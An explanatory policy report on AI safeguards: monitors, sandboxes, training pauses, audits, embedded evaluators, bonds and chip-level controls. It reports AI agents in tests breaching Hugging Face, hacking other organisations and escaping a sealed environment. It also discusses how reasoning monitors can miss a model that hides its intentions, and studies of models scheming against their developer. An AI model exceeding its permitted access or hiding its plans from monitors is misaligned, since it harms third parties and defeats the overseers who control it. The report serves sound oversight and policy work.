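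OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. It had built monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. But it didn't run them on the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face. It also left out the instructions, automatic reviews and filters that surround its released models. Five months before the attack, in February, it had said it was "accelerating" work on safeguards for internal use.

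One safeguard, the sealed environment, was in place but failed. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. If OpenAI had listed its safeguards before the tests began, it could truthfully have called the environment deployed and even verified, and readers would still have been too confident in it.

#### OpenAI's replay

After the attack, OpenAI concluded that the newer monitoring system it was running by late August would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate experiment using similar tests, a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

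Under OpenAI's current 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, a day's warning could have been enough to stop the tests before the breach. OpenAI would have lost some results if it had stopped them on the day of the alert. Instead, after the breach, it quarantined a model, delayed training and moved staff to security work, and California later sued the company.

At the 20% rate reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a test that uses $1 million of computing power costs another $200,000 to monitor. A serious breach might cost far more than that, but nobody knew in advance which test would go wrong, so its cost should be compared with the cost of monitoring every test.

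The replay is weak evidence of how much harm the monitoring would have prevented, partly because the monitor may have been tuned to the attack being replayed. OpenAI used investigators' findings to make its monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, but it doesn't say whether the "more than a day" estimate came from the improved version. A monitor tuned to one attack should do well on a recording of that attack but might miss a different one.

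A replay of known misbehaviour also doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 100,000 tests a week and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. The security team would get 100 false alarms a week, and a real alarm would look much like them. Staff might start responding more slowly or assuming that alerts are harmless.

A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff saw a real warning and let the test continue. If there was a 90% chance that the monitor would raise the alarm, a 50% chance that staff would take it seriously, and a 90% chance that they would then stop the agents in time, the chance of preventing the breach would be about 40% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9). If monitoring all tests cost $50 million a year, it would be worth the money only if the breaches expected without it would do more than $125 million of damage a year. The damage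 could easily exceed that once agents can break into other companies, but the replay alone doesn't show that it would.

The monitor also depends on what models write about their own reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that this writing doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives. In July, many agents described their plans openly, which makes the recording an easy test for the monitor, but a later model might write less about its plans.

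The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the attack, and the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour. This outside work gives good reason to believe the basic account of events, but less reason to trust the replay. To check the replay, outsiders would need to run the monitor on recordings they had chosen, including many harmless ones.

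### Work that waited

OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped some work while they improved their safeguards.

| | What stopped | When it could restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | After more evidence that its safeguards work and its models are aligned |
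| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | On 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The first stage of training for its next model | In January 2027, or later if safety progress is too slow |

TechSpot reports that OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and the "critical" hacking ability of its new Astra model. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring to more work. Smaller training runs and tests continued. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described the September pause as a response to a research model gaining limited internet access. Less than four weeks before that pause, the company had announced new controls to isolate risky work from the internet, so having controls back in place didn't guarantee that they would work.

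Later that month OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The unfinished safeguard was partly the model's training. A filter can sometimes be added in days, but if a model tends to exceed its instructions, its developer may have to retrain it.

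A pause that ends on a fixed date gives engineers time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will finish. OpenAI's hold on its largest run is closer to a release gate, because the run was supposed to wait for evidence. But OpenAI hasn't said how much evidence would be enough, and it decides for itself when that point is reached. An outsider who learned that the run had started couldn't tell whether the safeguards had passed or OpenAI had decided not to wait for them.

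Anthropic initially saw no need for a similar pause. In August it argued that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and it pointed to a 186-page risk report. Yet on 30 July it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it discovered while reviewing 141,000 test runs. The disclosure shows that some safeguards at Anthropic had failed or had been missing from the tests, although three organisations is a small number beside 141,000 runs and the guardrails may have improved by August.

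By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after dozens had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

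These details are more useful than a bare promise to be careful, because someone could count the staff and equipment they describe. They don't show how much safer the next model will be. Many of the 18,000 repairs could be trivial, and the total is also a sign of how many weaknesses existed before.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings partly support this. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If so, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year ago. But safety teams also have half as long to prepare for each improvement.

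The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was facing growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies. If investors and critics both reward a delay, a company may announce one even when it cares little about safety. However, one day's trading is poor evidence that investors reward delays. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so at least part of the news was old, and investors may have been responding to something else.

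Outsiders also can't easily check the reason for a delay, as Tech Trenches objected. Anthropic could start on time in January and say its safeguards had met the standard, or start in March because it was short of chips and say it had waited for safety. Its embedded evaluators might know whether such claims were true, if they have enough access.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also makes the larger promise that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. The promised action is clear, but unlike a proper if-then commitment, the promise leaves the company to judge when the condition has been met. It deserves much less credit than the six-week delay, which Anthropic had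 at least begun.

### How much a few cases can prove

Developers can deliver a promised safeguard in time for a release, as Anthropic did with its filters. But even a precise promise doesn't guarantee delivery. xAI published a precise limit and, a week later, released a coding model that exceeded it.

There are too few cases to estimate how often developers deliver promised safeguards, and the cases aren't a random sample. Developers have more reason to publicise a safeguard they finished than one they dropped. Suppose they keep half their promises, and the public hears about 90% of the kept ones but only 30% of the broken ones. Three-quarters of the cases the public knows about would then be successes.

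Critics' accounts have the opposite bias, because critics look for failures. The Midas Project had no reason to write about a safeguard that arrived on schedule and worked. Combining the two kinds of source won't reliably cancel out their biases, since nobody knows how large either bias is.

Relying on developers to report their own failures can also keep those failures hidden. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, but KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. A count of failed safeguards in August would have left Google out. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is far more detailed, but Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part.

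The cases suggest that it matters whether a company must have a safeguard in place before it can go ahead. Anthropic had said it wouldn't release a model above its threshold without ASL-3 protection, and the filters were ready on launch day. OpenAI let its July tests run without a monitor it already had, and the monitor was missing when it was needed. Other differences could explain the contrast, since Anthropic chose its own launch date and had been preparing for months. xAI also had a clear rule but went ahead by deciding that it didn't apply.

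None of these developers has yet shown that it would accept a very long delay. The pauses with known lengths ran from 11 days to about six weeks, and Anthropic said its filters used only a moderate amount of extra computing power. Such short delays are weak evidence about whether a developer would hold back a finished model for a year while rivals sold theirs.

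## How outsiders can tell a built safeguard from a promised one

Most of what the public knows about AI safeguards comes from the companies that run them. Customers of other technology firms, such as cloud providers, also can't check a company's security themselves. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

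A Type 1 report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls existed on that date and whether their design was suitable. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, which means the auditor tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year, and lists the failures. Applied to the misuse filter, the difference looks like this:

| State of the filter | What an auditor could examine | What the auditor could report |
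|---|---|---|
| Promised for July | The budget, the design and the names of the engineers assigned to it | Nothing about a working control. The company may describe its plans in a section the auditor doesn't vouch for |
| Switched on yesterday | The design, the live settings and a few test requests | Type 1: the filter exists and its design is suitable |
| Running for six months | Logs from a sample of days, changes to the settings, outages, and how staff handled alerts | Type 2: the filter worked over the period, apart from any listed failures |

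SOC 2 criteria cover areas such as security and confidentiality. They don't set how many dangerous biology questions a filter must block, so an auditor would need a separate standard for that, and skilled attackers to test the filter. Even a clean Type 2 report covers only a fixed period, such as six months, and doesn't show whether the controls kept working afterward.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

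Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were running when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But until April 2026 they screened none of the traffic on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

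The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, which is reassuring about the harm. But for eleven months the filters were deployed on the public service and not for the contractors, so anyone who described them simply as deployed was partly wrong.

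A Type 1 audit of the public service in June 2025 would have found a working filter. A Type 2 audit could have missed the gap too if the auditor had sampled from the filter's log, which didn't include unfiltered requests. The auditor would have needed the model's own record of requests. If contractors sent 1% of those requests, a random sample of 60 would have had a 45% chance of including at least one of theirs, and a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance. It would be easier to list every route to the model and send a test request through each one.

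### What each kind of evidence can confirm

Published reports are the easiest evidence to get, and their wording can show whether a company claims a safeguard is already in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company "expanded" its after-the-fact monitoring to cover most other internal use of AI agents. It also says the company is "building" controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protection, and plans to deploy a classifier "soon". A hurried reader could count three safeguards, but the company claims that only the monitoring is operating.

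A company's admissions are usually more credible than its assurances, because it has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. Outsiders know about the contractor gap, for example, because Anthropic disclosed it.

Reviewers can also test whether a report's evidence supports its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, relying heavily on a survey of 16 staff and on evidence it didn't publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The risk might still have been low, but the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the next report, in August, but had not done so when thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).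 METR later reviewed two sections of the August report (METR, *Updates*).

Reviewing a document without much help from the company is slow and leaves basic questions open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months on one published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer, partly because that would take the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers countered that severe harm doesn't always require stealth, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update. They could challenge the argument from outside, but they couldn't tell whether the "AI model" it described included guardrails,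 or whether Google had used the safety case when it decided to release the model.

Testers with access to a safeguard can find out whether it resists attack. In 2025, US government testers found two new security flaws in an AI agent that OpenAI had already released (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)). But a test covers only the version the testers saw, so any repair has to be tested too. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working safeguards, but the testers hadn't verified the fixes.

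An audit can go further by checking whether a company used its safeguards consistently over time. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work on how to audit leading AI developers, though it doesn't carry out audits. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from limited outside testing to scrutiny strict enough to support a treaty between rival states. Gallagher says the institute is only beginning to build the systems needed for verification. Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

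Until then, whistleblowers may be the only people who can quickly report that a filter is missing. ARI expects California to enforce its law through whistleblowers' tips, media reports and the attorney general's suspicions. An engineer can reveal something no auditor thought to ask about, but may know only one part of the system and may risk their career by speaking up.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed that account, according to a CNBC report reprinted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If employees are afraid to speak, outside reviews are weaker, because evaluators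 depend on employees to tell them where to look. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger legal protection for AI whistleblowers might win large majorities in the new Congress.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies soon delivered something on these promised safeguards.

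Anthropic made an awkward first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

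On 15 October, 33 days after the promise, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR was then the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to government examiners stationed permanently inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Unlike a bank, which can't ask its examiners to leave, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

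OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, but the agreements gave the groups less than he had pledged. The terms below come from the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article quotes the terms directly.

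| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a longer second stage intended |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
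| Publishing | No approval needed. Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, and METR may say so | OpenAI may ask for removals, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI also agreed that METR would study misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire would examine how its models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. These projects are useful, and Apollo's is especially relevant to a deployed safeguard because it examines whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model hiding its intentions.

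thezvi is right that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He also points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI promised a filter for July, METR's team could study the training run in detail without learning whether the filter was in place. At Anthropic, METR's remit includes safety practices, so it could ask to see the logs.

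AI companies have some reason to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators see trade secrets and may become targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

#### METR's review of Anthropic's data

A separate project shows how much can depend on what a company lets evaluators publish. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with a lot of uncertainty.

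Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. That is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, though it isn't the same as seeing the evidence. A second reviewer with access to the full version could make the public less dependent on METR's judgement without revealing the causes to rivals.

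The review bears on if-then commitments, even though it didn't test a filter, because outsiders also need to know whether the "if" has happened. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research seemed to have been crossed already. Without the review, only Anthropic would have been in a position to raise that possibility. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood.

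### Passing a weak test

Giving auditors good access doesn't help much if the company has promised very little. If it commits in its framework only to "consider" a filter, and managers consider one and reject it, an auditor can truthfully report complete compliance. A customer who sees only the word "compliant" may assume something is screening requests.

Gallagher compares this with financial auditing, where companies follow accounting rules written by others. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would decide what results safeguards must achieve and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve and check those results.

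The main objection to writing standards into law, which Dean Ball raised in defence of SB 53, is that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to specify the best ones. For example, a statute built around the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass would give a regulator very little information. ARI adds that amending a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the change, so it wants an agency to have the power to set and revise standards.

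Moving the details from a statute to an expert body deals with much of the objection, but that body may struggle to find independent experts. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. A standards body that borrowed staff from those companies might write rules the companies already met. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Attack tests are harder to game than reports, provided the company doesn't know the attacks in advance.

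### Gates, deadlines, bonds and chips

Outsiders can also change what happens if the filter doesn't arrive.

Outsiders can tell most directly from a release gate, which holds a model back until its safeguards are finished, but it matters who controls the gate. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 off general release until it had finished the safeguards for Fable 5, a version with the same weights and broader filters. Anthropic controlled that gate and could have opened it early. In the United States, no outside body has a general power to stop a release because a safeguard is missing. Hatheway reports that even the government review under discussion in May 2026 wouldn't necessarily have blocked a model.

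Amodei's November proposals would change that. WPXI quotes a call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a further wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, and quotes critics who think these proposals are too weak. A developer loses sales while it waits for outside approval, and the government would need enough skilled testers to avoid delaying safe models too. A large customer can act without Congress by refusing to switch the model on for its own staff until the filter passes a test.

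Dated milestones with automatic consequences are a milder option. The company could agree to pass an outside test by 1 June and to have the filter on every route to the model by 1 July. If it missed either date, the model would stop answering detailed biology questions until the company caught up. The consequence has to be automatic because a regulator or customer who must choose to act can be persuaded to wait another month.

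A customer could write this into a contract today, and a regulator could attach it to an approval or to a commitment under Article 93. The terms are easy to draft, but a rigid deadline can stop useful work when a sound filter is three days late, and it can tempt testers to pass a poor one. An outside tester should therefore be able to grant a short extension. No leading AI developer appears to have accepted such terms for a promised safeguard. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, for instance, no model is automatically restricted.

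A company can back its promised delivery date with a financial bond. It deposits money with a third party and gets it back only when testers confirm that the filter works. Unlike a fine, a bond doesn't have to be larger to offset the chance of the company not getting caught, because the company loses the money unless it proves delivery. If skipping the filter would save $50 million, a $60 million bond would be enough to remove the incentive, provided the testers were reliable. Locking up $60 million for six months at 8% a year would cost the company about $2.4 million.

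Regulators already require bonds from wetland banks, and a customer or insurer could ask an AI developer for one, but bonds for AI safeguards are still only an idea. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $60 million in little more than a day, so it might forfeit a bond of that size to avoid a delay that would cost it more. If an attack did $5 billion of harm, a $60 million bond would also cover only about 1% of the victims' losses.

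Hardware could enforce some limits without relying on the company's later choices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it does next. For example, a data centre's chips might halt a large training run that lacked a current licence. Governments would probably have to require the chips, and an international body would oversee the design, the factories and a register of where the chips went.

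Aarne and Petrie suggest that security might add 5% to the cost of a chip, or 10% if rival countries each supplied their own protective parts. They also propose sending one in every thousand finished devices for detailed inspection. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But stealing a model might take only one compromised chip, which this inspection would catch 0.1% of the time. The proposal therefore also depends on guarded factories and on chips that disable themselves when someone tampers with them.

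Some components of this system exist, but the complete system does not yet. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the US government, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, to speed up work on verification technology. Older chips without the extra processor would also stay in use for years. A chip might one day prove that the July filter's software was running, but people would still have to attack the filter to find out whether it worked.
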